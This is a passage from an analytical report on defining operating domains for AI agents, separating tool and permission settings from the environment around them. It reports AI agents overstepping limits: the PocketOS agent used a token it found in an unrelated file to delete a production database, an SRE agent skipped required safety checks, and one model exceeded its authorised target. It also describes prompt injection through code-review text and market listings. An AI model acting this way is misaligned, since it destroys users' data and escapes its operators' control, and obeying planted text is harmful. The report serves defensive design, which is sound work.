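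Dividing the material also creates a danger that each group could find nothing wrong with its own part while the combination is unsafe. In the ACAP, the department that adopts the agent is mainly responsible for describing the operating context, with help from IT and data governance. The deployment owner mainly settles the permissions, with risk and compliance staff, and engineers mainly design the controls. Suppose the people describing the expenses agent's context record that its inbox accepts mail from anyone, and the people settling its permissions let it send email. Both arrangements are ordinary, but together they let a stranger's message cause the agent to send out private data. With a single list, the same reader would at least see both facts.

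Before the company can build anything, the deployment owner and the person accountable for the risk must both approve the whole draft of the ACAP. The playbook describes the ACAP as a "single, living document", and any significant change to it must be recorded as a new version. The deployer therefore sees everything at once, even though tools and surroundings are mostly in different sections. The need for a joint decision is a good reason to have one document, but the document doesn't have to be one undivided list.

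A single list may not help much with the joint decision. If "inbox accepts mail from anyone" is line 4 and "may send email" is line 19, the manager still has to notice that they are dangerous together. The case for a combined score is stronger because it accounts for some of these combinations in advance. MSD, a pharmaceutical company whose practice IMDA describes, assigns its agents to five levels of agency based on factors that include permissions, human oversight, and the scope of data and context. Agents at the lower levels go through a light review, those in the middle need an impact assessment, and those at the highest levels require technical controls beyond monitoring. A combined score is convenient for deciding how much attention an agent deserves but less useful for deciding what to change, because two agents might reach the same level for different reasons, one through broad permissions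 and the other through sensitive data.

Another of IMDA's cases shows a company approving combinations directly. Dayos, which sells software for automating business processes, replaced its own system for IT requests with an agent. Before launch, it scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The scores determined what the agent may do:

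| Type of request | Share of requests | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | 60% | Resolve the request with the user; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| Failed connections between systems, corrections to how data maps from one system to another | 30% | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer has to approve |
| Production deployments, security changes, changes to permissions | 10% | Nothing |

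The left-hand column describes requests that employees would send with or without an agent. The right-hand column is configuration. Whoever approves the table approves both columns together, row by row, and can see which permission goes with each kind of request. Dayos plans to reconsider some of the requests in the last row as safeguards improve. That would change the right-hand column, but employees would still ask for the same security changes.

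## What goes wrong when a list of tools and permissions stands in for a domain?

A deployer can learn from a list of tools and permissions what an agent may do, but not whether it is still working in the conditions its developer designed it for. This causes four problems. The agent can leave its domain without anyone noticing, testers may try every setting without varying the conditions, a general tool such as a browser gives little idea of where the agent will act, and the company may not know who has to deal with a change. The first two problems are serious for almost any agent. The third is less serious when the tools are narrow, and the fourth is milder than it looks. Security engineers have a good reply, which is that a company can enforce permissions but not conditions such as the contents of an inbox.

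### Domain exits go unnoticed

Suppose the expenses agent has had the same tools and permissions since launch. The supplier of the expense system then changes the amount field to expect the currency of the employee's home office instead of the currency on the receipt. The agent keeps entering hotel bills in euros, so some employees are reimbursed the wrong amount. Comparing the agent's settings with the approved list would not reveal the problem, because they still match.

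In the notation used earlier, the actual environment e has left D(c), the domain for configuration c. An alarm that uses only the list computes a function of c, so its output stays the same as long as c does, whatever happens to e. It can't detect that e has left the domain, just as inspecting a car's speed limiter can't show whether it is raining.

Microsoft describes a real case involving its Azure SRE Agent, which responds to faults in cloud systems. The agent had instructions to complete five safety checks before shutting down any virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). In this case, the logging service that the checks relied on failed after the agent had completed only three. The agent matched the situation to an earlier one in which a shutdown had been safe, and went ahead. Microsoft calls this "Right authority, wrong action." The logging failure did not change the agent's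 authority, but if its ODD had included "the logging service is available", it would have been a domain exit, and the agent would have needed a fallback such as handing the decision to an engineer.

Writing that line down would not have been enough, because the instructions already required all five checks and the agent went ahead without them. Something other than the model has to test whether the service is running and stop the agent if it isn't.

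Without a written domain, a company can still notice trouble from tool errors and employees' complaints about wrong payments. But the complaints come after the mistakes, and with no record of the conditions that mattered, somebody then has to work out which one changed.

### Tests that vary only the settings

A tester with a list of ten permissions can switch each one on or off, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. She could test every combination on the same twenty neatly scanned receipts and still not know how the agent handles a crumpled one.

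In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) show experimentally how much this can matter. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 act as an assistant for electronic medical records, with tasks such as checking patients' records and ordering medication, and counted the runs in which it broke at least one of 23 rules in its instructions. In some runs it had two generic tools for sending web requests, and in others it had eight tools that each did one specific job. In 300 ordinary tasks, a simulated user wanted only to get the work done, while in 50 adversarial tasks the user tried to manipulate the agent into breaking a rule.

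| Tools | Runs with a violation, ordinary tasks | Runs with a violation, adversarial tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Two generic web-request tools | 39% | 78% |
| Eight specific tools | 23% | 62% |
| Eight specific tools, with code that blocks violations | 0% | 0% |

Without the blocking code, adversarial users raised the violation rate by 39 percentage points, whichever tools the agent had. Switching the agent from generic to specific tools lowered the rate by 16 points, regardless of the kind of user. If a fraction q of a hospital's requests were adversarial, the agent with eight tools would break a rule in about 23 + 39q per cent of runs. The hospital can't work out q from a list of tools, because q depends on who uses the system.

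The 39-point figure shouldn't be applied to real hospitals. A language model wrote the adversarial tasks to provoke violations, and most hospital staff are presumably less determined to do so. Fifty tasks is also a small sample.

A more extreme result comes from a test with Duke University on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% in a familiar game environment with a hand-crafted harness, but 0% in an unfamiliar one. A developer who tested only the familiar environment would not have foreseen the failure in the other.

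Tests of settings are enough to show that an agent can't take a particular action. If the company removes the email tool and the agent has no other way to send a message, the agent won't send one, whatever is in the inbox, so the tester doesn't need a sample of inboxes.

### General tools and narrow ones

A shell lets an agent run typed commands on a computer. Permission to use one covers reading a file, but also deleting it, installing software and contacting any machine the network allows. Permission to use a browser likewise covers the company's travel portal and most of the rest of the web. Each permission is a single line on a list, and a deployer can't learn much from that line about where the agent will go.

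Hong and colleagues distinguish two types of agent by their tasks and tools. A general-purpose agent, such as the coding assistant Claude Code, takes on an open-ended range of tasks with broadly applicable tools. A domain-specific agent has a fixed range of tasks and only the tools it needs for them. One example is an airline customer-service agent that can look up and refund tickets but can't browse the internet or run arbitrary code.

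Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks of agent security and safety to see how researchers specify safe behaviour for general-purpose and domain-specific agents. They searched for papers from January 2022 to March 2026 and classified the rules that each benchmark gave its agents. They found that 61% of the benchmarks gave no rules, and another 24% gave only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without explaining the word. Five of the 25 benchmarks for domain-specific agents had checkable rules for the agent as a whole. None of the 55 for general-purpose agents did, although one had checkable rules for individual tasks.

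Hong and colleagues explain that people can list the requirements in advance when tasks and tools are limited. That is plausible, but 20 of the 25 domain-specific benchmarks still lacked such rules, so narrow tools make the rules easier to write but don't ensure that anyone writes them. The benchmarks also reflect what researchers pay attention to, which may not be what companies need.

A narrow tool list can bound part of a domain well. Judging from the airline example, this seems to require that each tool reach one known system and accept only a limited range of inputs. A tool that cancels tickets and accepts only a ticket number, for example, can't reach a hospital's records. A deployer can then tell from the list which system the agent will change and nearly everything it could do there. The list is less informative when it includes generic web requests, because the agent composes those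 requests itself.

Even a narrow list leaves out the people the agent deals with and the state of the records. The airline benchmark in the study includes customers who ask for refunds that the airline's policy forbids. With the same narrow tools and no code to block forbidden actions, GPT-5 broke a checkable rule in 20% of the 50 tasks, and the older GPT-4o did so in 52%. One rule is that the agent must not cancel a booking if the customer has already flown part of it, and the list of tools doesn't show whether she has.

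Two agents with identical tool lists can behave differently if they run on different models. If the tools are general, the model may also affect which systems the agent touches. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test in which models faced difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

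### Who deals with a change

When an agent starts to fail, the company has to find out whether somebody changed the agent or something changed around it. An administrator who gave the agent permission to send email can withdraw it the same afternoon, but she can't restore the expense system's old currency field, because the supplier controls it, or prevent strangers from writing to the inbox. Changes to settings need approval and a way to undo them, while changes in the agent's surroundings need someone to watch for them and probably new tests afterwards.

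However, the two responses often overlap. The first step is often to stop the agent, whatever the cause. After that, the best response to a change in the environment may be to change a setting, such as withdrawing the agent's permission to send messages while its inbox is full of malicious ones. In a small company, the same person may handle both responses. Distinguishing the two kinds of change therefore helps mostly with diagnosing problems and deciding who should monitor what.

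Unclear ownership is most likely to cause trouble with outside tool providers. Agents can use tools on other companies' servers through MCP, a common protocol for connecting models to software. Microsoft found that such a server could silently expand what it did after a customer had started using it, and that the protocol had no mechanism for detecting this. The customer's list would still have the same entry for that server, and whoever approved it would have little reason to look at it again, because nobody at the customer's company had changed anything.

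### The same games with two harnesses

A description of the environment alone would also be incomplete, because settings partly determine whether the agent can handle it. ARC-AGI-3 provides unusually clear evidence of this, since its operator tests the same models on the same games with different harnesses. In these turn-based games, the agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. Scores compare the agent's efficiency with that of human players, so a score of 70% doesn't mean the agent won 70% of the games.

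ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, uses two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it select notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's own features for preserving reasoning between requests and condensing long conversations. ARC Prize says the two "answer different evaluation questions" and reports their results separately.

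In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% (ARC Prize, *Results*), using the Provider Adapter. It scored 70.3% with the Standard harness (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Two earlier models had similar gaps.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

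The choice of harness can change which model ranks first. ARC Prize lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, presumably also with an adapter, which puts it behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2% under the Standard harness.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* breaks down the September results by reasoning effort. With the Standard harness, the score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. Effort hardly mattered with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% there with reasoning effort set to none. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run.

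OpenAI had already investigated the reason in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the benchmark's public games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems with the official harness of the time. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Using the same model and games, OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of dropping them. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI tested both changes together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

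A list of tools and permissions would not show any of these differences. ARC Prize treats the available moves as part of the game and declares any extra tools, and the differences it describes between its harnesses concern memory. Two versions of GPT-6.2 Astra therefore had the same tool list but scored 70.3% and 100%. Such a list is a poor substitute for a domain, and this evidence suggests that it doesn't adequately describe the configuration either.

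Some settings also contain assumptions about the environment. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings available to every user but rules out harnesses built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. The Duke result shows that this distinction matters outside competitions too, because a harness made for one environment may be useless in another. A deployer can't tell from a list of the agent's tools whether her harness is general-purpose.

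### What enforcement can and can't replace

A security engineer might object to this focus on the environment and argue that limits belong in configuration, where software can enforce them. A company can't control who writes to its agent or foresee every state of its systems, but it can decide what the agent is able to do.

Microsoft designs its agent largely on this principle. It assumes that the agent will eventually do the wrong thing, because of malicious input or its own mistake, and puts the controls where the agent can't reach them. For example, when a tool needs a password or access token, it receives a placeholder. A separate program exchanges the placeholder for a real credential that works for one request to one approved destination. Microsoft's slogan is "The environment is the policy", but "environment" here means the sandbox and network limits that Microsoft sets for the agent,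 which this report calls configuration.

Hong and colleagues provide good evidence for enforcement in their study of symbolic guardrails, which are checks in ordinary program code that run before a tool call takes effect. They examined 126 requirements for the airline agent, the medical assistant and an in-car voice assistant, and judged that guardrails could enforce 93 of them, or 74%. All but five of these needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. Language models wrote the medical requirements, so the exact percentage may not carry over to real hospitals.

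The guardrails reduced violations to zero because they rejected every call that broke a rule they covered. More surprisingly, the agents didn't get worse at their work. With GPT-5, the in-car assistant's success rate rose from 59% to 72% and the medical assistant's from 59% to 67%. The airline agent's rose from 68% to 70%, which could easily be chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that an agent whose call is blocked learns from the error message and tries a safer alternative.

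If a block covers every route to an action, the probability of that action is zero in every environment, so nobody has to know what the environment is like. For preventing that action, such a block is better than any description of the environment. A company should use one wherever it can, just as a carmaker should fit a speed limiter instead of a warning sign if a car must never exceed 60 km/h.

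An operational design domain describes the conditions in which a system is designed to function, which involves more than preventing harmful actions. An expenses agent with no email tool can't leak anything by email, but it may still misread receipts in Portuguese. A useful agent also needs permission to take some actions, and whether those actions are right often depends on the circumstances. Microsoft acknowledges that this is true of its own agent. Restarting a disposable test machine is routine, but restarting one that other systems depend on could be disastrous, and the two cases can't be told apart from the command alone. Microsoft wants to judge each action by the operation, its target and the evidence for it, but calls this the least settled part of its design. For now, the agent may read freely, needs human approval for every change and can't delete anything.

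Enforcement also depends on knowledge of the environment. A guardrail can stop the airline agent from cancelling a partly flown booking only if it can look up which flights have departed. If the airline records departures late, the guardrail will let through cancellations it should block. In the medical experiment, Hong and colleagues left out ten rules they considered enforceable because writing the checks required medical knowledge they lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

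Guardrails could not enforce the remaining 33 requirements as written. One forbids the airline agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, but doesn't define what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest a stricter version that blocks compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can enforce that, but a customer who writes "I want my money back" won't get compensation. The limit on the agent would be more reliable, but the airline would have to add to the ODD the condition that customers reply with that exact word.

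## Are target systems, counterparties and content sources part of the environment?

Target systems, counterparties and content sources are mostly part of the environment. The company's expense system, the people who write to the expenses agent and the text in its inbox would all still exist if the company switched the agent off. But each has a related configuration setting that people describe in nearly the same words, so an entry such as "customer database" or "web search" could refer to either the setting or the part of the environment.

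| Dimension | Fact about the environment | Setting often confused with it |
|---|---|---|
| Target system | What the expense system does when it receives a request to delete a claim | The credential that lets the agent make the request |
| Counterparty | Who writes to the agent, and what they want | The rule on who may write to it |
| Content source | What the emails and web pages contain | The tool that fetches them |

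In every row, the fact can change while the setting stays the same. Researchers have measured the effects of such changes fairly well for counterparties and less well for content sources, while the best evidence for target systems comes from accidents.

### A production database deleted in nine seconds

A coding agent's target systems include code repositories, databases and the hosting services that keep a company's software online. The agent reaches them with credentials such as API tokens, which are strings of characters that a program sends with a request to prove it has permission. Inspecting a token is a poor way to find out what it gives access to.

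Two first-hand accounts describe a case from April 2026. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the customer's side. Crane founded PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the side of Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's database.

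On 24 April, PocketOS's coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in staging, a copy of the company's system meant for testing. It came across a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to its task, and deleted the volume in nine seconds with a single request to Railway. The volume held the production database that PocketOS's customers were using.

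The next morning, car rental firms had no records of the people who came to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway later recovered the database.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later account of its reasons is weak evidence of what caused the action. But if this account is right, the agent was wrong about the target, and checking its own permissions would not have corrected the mistake.

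| Fact on 24 April | Classification | What someone would have to alter |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could read files unrelated to its task and send web requests | Setting of the agent | The agent's permissions |
| The agent's instructions warned against irreversible Git commands | Setting of the agent | The instructions |
| A token in one of those files gave access to the whole Railway account | Hard to classify | The token, or where PocketOS stored it |
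| Railway's API deleted volumes immediately | Fact about the target | Railway's software |
| The volume held production data | Fact about the target | Where PocketOS kept its data |
| Deleting the volume also removed its backups from view | Fact about the target | How Railway handled backups |

In its explanation, the agent quoted the rule about Git, a program that tracks versions of code. Read literally, that rule doesn't cover a request to a hosting company.

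The two accounts differ on the backups. Crane, writing before anyone knew whether Railway could recover the data, says that Railway stores a volume's backups in the volume itself, so they were deleted with it. Abdelwahab says that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, and that Railway also keeps copies elsewhere for disaster recovery. In either case, what happened to the backups depended on how Railway's system works, and it would have been the same if an engineer had sent the request.

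The token is harder to classify because PocketOS never meant the agent to have it. The company had created it to add and remove web domains. Without the agent, the token would still have been in its file and given access to the account, and cancelling it would have interrupted the work on domains. By the tests in this report, it was part of the agent's environment until the agent picked it up, and from then on it served as a permission. If PocketOS had issued the agent a token for its task, that token would have been ordinary configuration.

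A complete list of an agent's permissions would have to include every credential the agent could find. PocketOS could have listed every credential it had given the agent and still left out the one the agent used to delete the database.

Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about whether PocketOS could have made a narrower token. Crane says every Railway token is effectively unlimited. Abdelwahab lists several kinds, including tokens for a single project that customers can limit to one environment, such as staging. Both may be partly right. Crane wanted a token limited to one kind of operation, such as managing domains, and Abdelwahab's list includes no ordinary token of that kind. But a token limited to staging should have kept the agent away from production data, unless PocketOS needed the same token for its live domains. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process made the broadest token the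 easiest to create.

Railway then changed the target system by adding a 48-hour delay to volume deletions requested through its API. These had taken effect at once, although customers who deleted a volume through the website already had 48 hours to undo it. If an agent with the same model, instructions and token sent the same request now, PocketOS could restore the volume the next day. Nobody has rerun the agent to check, but the delay is in Railway's software and applies regardless of who sends the request.

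The token and the delay are separate remedies. *Tools Give Models Hands* (petermccannstrain) rates each tool from 0 to 3 on how far a wrong call can reach, how hard the result is to undo, and how late anyone outside the agent would notice. The highest score decides, and a 3 on any of them rules out unattended use. Railway's deletion call would have scored 3 for undoing before the delay was added and perhaps 2 after it, since a person can now reliably reverse the deletion. With an account-wide token, its reach would still score 3, so the method would still rule out unattended use. These scores are inferred from the rubric, but they illustrate that one of a tool's scores can fall because another company has changed its software.

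A target's state can matter as much as its rules. petermccannstrain also retells the February 2026 deletion of a database belonging to DataTalks.Club, a community for data engineers. Its founder was using the coding agent Claude Code with Terraform, a program that builds cloud systems from a written description. Terraform keeps a record, called a state file, of which parts already exist. The agent couldn't find this file, so Terraform had no record of the existing system. The agent ran a command that destroyed the live system, including a database of almost two million rows. Amazon's support team helped restore the database within about a day.

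The agent was allowed to run Terraform whether or not the state file was present. Like the logging service in Microsoft's case, the file should have been listed in the agent's ODD, and a short program could have checked for it before the agent started.

### Counterparties who are quick, difficult or skilled

The expenses agent's main counterparties are the employees who send it requests. A login check determines who may write to it, but the environment includes which employees write on a given day, how patient they are, and whether one of them is inflating a claim.

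The order in which counterparties reply can change what an agent does. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which assistant agents bought meals or building work for customers from service agents representing businesses. The assistants accepted the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely chose the third. When hiring contractors, GPT-4.1, the least biased model, chose the first proposal in 60% of cases and the third in 13.3%.

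Because the models favor early proposals, their choices depend on which business replies first, which is a property of the market. An assistant that takes the first acceptable offer will serve its customer well if the best restaurant also has the fastest software. If a worse restaurant installs a faster system, the customer gets a worse meal even though the assistant hasn't changed.

The same market also shows why permission to contact someone should not be treated as actual contact. Bansal and colleagues measured welfare as the value of a customer's order minus its price, counting the value only if the order met every requirement. When they let a search return up to 100 businesses instead of three, most models still contacted only a small fraction of them. In a market of 100 customers and 300 restaurants, welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The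 researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and all of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the declines may differ in size for newer models.

The best evidence on the effect of a counterparty's manner is newer and comes from *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which had 13 language models negotiate prices with a simulated buyer or seller. A fixed program decided the counterparty's offers, and a separate language model only put those decisions into words. Every negotiating model received the same kind of instructions and faced the same set of starting situations, while the counterparty varied across six types.

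The score is the share of the available gain that the agent secures. Suppose a seller will accept no less than $40 and a buyer will pay no more than $60, so there is $20 to divide. A buyer's agent that agrees on $45 keeps $15 of that and scores 0.75. If the two sides fail to agree, it scores 0. The table gives averages for four of the six types, each from 100 negotiations in which a deal was possible.

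| Negotiator | Adversarial | Candid | Taciturn | Stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.578 | 0.614 | 0.675 | 0.694 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.590 | 0.663 | 0.678 | 0.725 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.455 | 0.505 | 0.517 | 0.596 |
| A program that concedes 30% of its remaining room with each offer | 0.400 | 0.375 | 0.377 | 0.389 |

An adversarial counterpart bargains hard and uses pressuring language. A candid one reveals its attitude through its wording, a taciturn one keeps its wording neutral, and a stochastic one makes erratic offers. Each average has a margin of error of roughly 0.05 or 0.06, so small differences between them mean little. But with the same settings throughout, Claude Opus 4.7 kept 0.116 more of the gain against stochastic counterparts than against adversarial ones.

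The simple program in the last row did no worse against adversarial counterparts than against the others, so the language models' shares fell because of how the models responded to hard bargaining. This is what one would expect if risk depends on configuration and environment together, as in D(c). An ODD line such as "counterparties may bargain aggressively" describes a condition that only some negotiators can handle.

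The counterpart's wording affected the models' results even though it had no effect on the counterpart's offers. All 13 models kept a smaller share, by 0.009 to 0.063, when the counterpart's language revealed its attitude than when it was neutral. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly messages led the models to concede too much, even though the revealing language gave them more information.

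The study gives some support to the view that the choice of model matters more than the choice of counterpart. Bargaining style varied much more between models than it did for a single model across types of counterpart. Against the same adversarial counterpart, GLM-5.1 kept 0.135 more of the gain than GPT-5.4, slightly more than the gap between Claude Opus 4.7's best and worst counterparts. The counterpart still matters because a company chooses its model and knows when it has changed it, while its suppliers can become more aggressive without telling anyone.

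A counterparty's skill is another variable. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models traded real goods belonging to 69 employees, who had each told a model beforehand what they wanted to buy and sell. The company ran four versions of the market. In two, Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, represented everyone. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead.

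Opus agents sold items for an average of $24.18 when a Haiku agent was buying and $18.63 when another Opus agent was buying. These averages cover different items, so the $5.55 gap may partly reflect what people bought. Among the 161 items that sold in at least two versions of the market, an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less for the same item. That is still a fair amount, since half of all items sold for $12 or less.

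The model that the buyer's agent runs on is configuration in that agent's ODD, but it is part of the environment in the ODD for the seller's agent, because the seller can't control it any more than it can control the buyer's budget.

Employees controlled their agents' instructions, and some told them to bargain aggressively, but this had little effect. These agents did not sell items for significantly more once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices the employees had set, and they did not pay significantly less when buying. In this market, at least, the model on the other side of a deal mattered more than an instruction to bargain aggressively.

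The employees also failed to notice the difference. They rated the fairness of deals at 4.06 out of 7 when Haiku had represented them and 4.05 when Opus had, where 4 meant fair to both parties. A company that waits for complaints may therefore never learn that its agent is dealing with more skilful counterparties than before, so it would have to track prices instead.

### The same tools with different text

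A content source, such as a web page, an inbox or a colleague's document, is separate from the tool that retrieves its text, though people tend to confuse the two. Whether the agent may search the web is a fact about the agent, but the results of a search depend on what people have written and may change from day to day.

The distinction matters because of prompt injection, in which someone writes text so that an agent will follow the instructions in it. Findy's *Security practices for running AI coding agents safely*, a company guide, distinguishes direct injection, where the instructions are in the request itself, from indirect injection, where they are in something the agent reads while carrying out another task. In the guide's example, an agent reviews proposed code changes. The person proposing a change adds a sentence to the description, worded like guidance for reviewers, that tells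 the agent to approve the change and report no problems.

The attack works because a language model receives the user's request, the code and the planted sentence as one stream of text, and nothing in the stream reliably marks which parts the model should obey. The attacker needs only a text box that strangers can edit, not access to the agent, a malicious program or a flaw in the tools. Findy concludes that a company can't reliably filter out such sentences and should limit what the agent can do.

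Text can cause this kind of trouble unintentionally. A manual may include a command for its human readers to run, and an agent asked only to summarise the manual may run it. So the relevant fact about a source is who can write to it, whether or not they are hostile. That fact holds with or without the agent, so it is an environment attribute. It is also often easier to establish than the current content of the text.

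Bansal and colleagues tested injection in their market by changing businesses' descriptions of themselves. The assistants could take the same actions in every case. One version was honest, while others claimed fake awards, invented satisfied customers or spread fear about competitors. Two contained injections. The milder posed as a system instruction to choose a particular restaurant, and the stronger announced an emergency and warned assistants not to contact the competitors.

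With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, the injections often diverted every payment to the business that had planted them. The two open models also paid more to businesses that invented awards or popularity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the same descriptions with the same tools and was almost unaffected. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of the tactics but was somewhat vulnerable to the stronger injection in the restaurant market.

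These results come from invented businesses and a few fixed texts. Newer models may well be unaffected by these texts, but a determined attacker would write new ones. The experiment's design is more useful than its results. Only the text changed, so the diverted payments can be attributed to it. A description of the assistant that listed "search, message, pay" would have been the same in the honest and dishonest markets.

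The order of the text can also matter. In another test, a search returned three businesses that were identical except for their place in the list. The leading models chose each one close to a third of the time, as a model with no preference would, but Qwen3-4B chose the last one 57.1% of the time when looking for a restaurant and 66.7% when looking for a contractor. The operator of a search service could therefore redirect that agent's spending by sorting its results differently.

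Zhang and colleagues found that content can also help an agent. They changed what their negotiators could read about a counterpart but kept the counterpart the same. In one version, the model received accurate probabilities for the counterpart's price limit, urgency and attitude, and in another it received the true values. They compared the results with a reference strategy calculated from the simulator's rules.

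Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the probabilities closed only 1% of the gap between its usual results and the reference, while giving it the true values took it past the reference. GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing from either, and about 98% of its gap remained even with the true values. An ODD that required "accurate information about the counterparty" would therefore set a condition that matters for Claude Opus 4.7 but hardly matters for GPT-4o-mini. It would also need to specify the kind of information, since Claude Opus 4.7 gained much more from the true values than from the probabilities.

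A further version of the benchmark shows how hard it can be to isolate the effect of content outside a careful experiment. It gave 11 of the models product descriptions and typical prices from Amazon, and all 11 then lost less from a counterpart's revealing language than before. But using real products also narrowed the range of prices both sides could accept, from typically about a quarter of the permitted prices to about 1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose by 0.032 and Kimi K2.6's fell by 0.099, and the study can't show how much of either change was due to the text.

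### How far the agent shapes what it meets

Target systems, counterparties and content sources all depend partly on what the agent does. The PocketOS agent removed a database from its own environment. Counterparties respond to offers, and some of the simulated negotiators reacted mainly to the agent's latest behavior. An agent's content sources may also include notes it wrote earlier.

Sutton and Barto's function p(s′, r | s, a) describes the environment by how it responds to each action, which suggests that an environment attribute can be a rule of response as well as a current state. For example, "the API deletes volumes immediately" is a rule that was true before the agent acted, and the agent's request triggered it without changing it. "The database is missing" became true because of what the agent did. An ODD for a coding agent should include such response rules, while the damage an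 agent has done should be recorded in its incident reports.

On this view, target systems are the most clearly environmental of the three, at least when another company runs them. Their rules are usually fixed and written down, and apply equally to people and programs. The company deploying the agent may own the target, in which case it can change the rules. PocketOS could choose how often Railway backed up its data, but the schedule would protect the data from an engineer's mistakes as well as the agent's, so it remains a fact about the target.

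Counterparties are also part of the environment, but an ODD has to describe them by how they tend to behave. "Suppliers rarely concede unless the agent does" can hold throughout a negotiation, whereas "the supplier will offer $50" may be false as soon as the agent makes a poor opening bid. Descriptions of tendencies are harder to verify than a rule about deletion, and the company may have to estimate them from past dealings.

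Content sources are the hardest of the three to separate from system configuration, because the harness controls what the model reads. In TERMS-Bench, for example, the harness showed the model only the last six rounds of the negotiation. Similarly, a malicious page has no effect on the agent if the harness never fetches it. The page is an environment attribute and its selection is a configuration setting, so what is in the agent's context depends on both.

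The agent's own notes are the hardest case to classify. If the agent summarises a web page that contains an injection, the planted instruction may survive in the summary and affect the next task. Findy warns that text doesn't become trustworthy by passing through the agent. The notes would remain if the company removed the agent, and they may contain text written by strangers. It seems safest to treat them like any other content source, even though the agent wrote them.

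### Allowlists

An allowlist names what an agent may use and blocks everything else. Findy's examples for coding agents include a list with tools for reading and searching files but none for changing them, one that allows edits only in a certain folder, and one that allows fetching pages only from a certain website. Findy prefers allowlists to lists of forbidden actions because a company can list what a task needs but can't foresee every way of doing harm.

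The allowlist entry "The agent may fetch pages from docs.example.com" restricts the agent rather than describing the world, even though it names a site. Employees can still visit any site, and the contents of docs.example.com are the same with or without the entry. The entry would still be accurate if a stranger gained the ability to edit the site's pages.

The list nevertheless affects how much of the world the company has to describe. The environment e can be divided into parts e₁, e₂, …, eₙ, one for the contents of each website. If the list permits only sites 1 and 2, and the agent can't read the other sites' contents by any other route, then the risk from web content depends only on e₁ and e₂. Two environments that differ only in the contents of site 3 are then equally safe for this agent, so the company can leave site 3 out of its analysis. It still has to find out who writes the pages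 on sites 1 and 2. This is an inference from the notation used for D(c).

The PocketOS deletion shows how easily restrictions can miss a route. Railway already offered agents a connection with a fixed set of tools and a choice of which projects they could reach. The agent bypassed it with curl, a command-line program for sending web requests. Findy recommends blocking curl and similar programs so that all web traffic has to go through the tool with the allowlist. That might have stopped the agent, or the agent might have sent the request with a different program. A network allowlist that left out Railway's address would have been harder to get around.

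Lists of permitted senders have a different gap, because they control who can contact the agent but not who wrote the text it reads. Suppose the expenses agent accepts email only from company addresses, and an employee forwards a hotel's invoice email that contains an injection. The agent reads the message because the employee is on the list. A company that treats the list as a description of its content sources will wrongly believe that the agent reads only what employees wrote. Outside tool services can create the same gap, since they may change what they return while the customer's list stays the same.

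Some lists of names do describe a domain. For example, a developer might publish a list of the expense systems it designed the agent for. This is closer to the Chinese vehicle standard's use of "allowed", where an allowed expressway is one the car can handle. The list doesn't block anything, so a customer could still try connecting the agent to an unlisted system.

A company might well copy the developer's list into its allowlist, so that the agent can connect only to systems it was designed for. The two lists would then contain the same names but mean different things. If the supplier of a listed expense system redesigns it, the developer's list may become wrong, because the agent was designed for the old version. The allowlist would still be correct about where the agent may connect, so the agent could connect to the redesigned system anyway.

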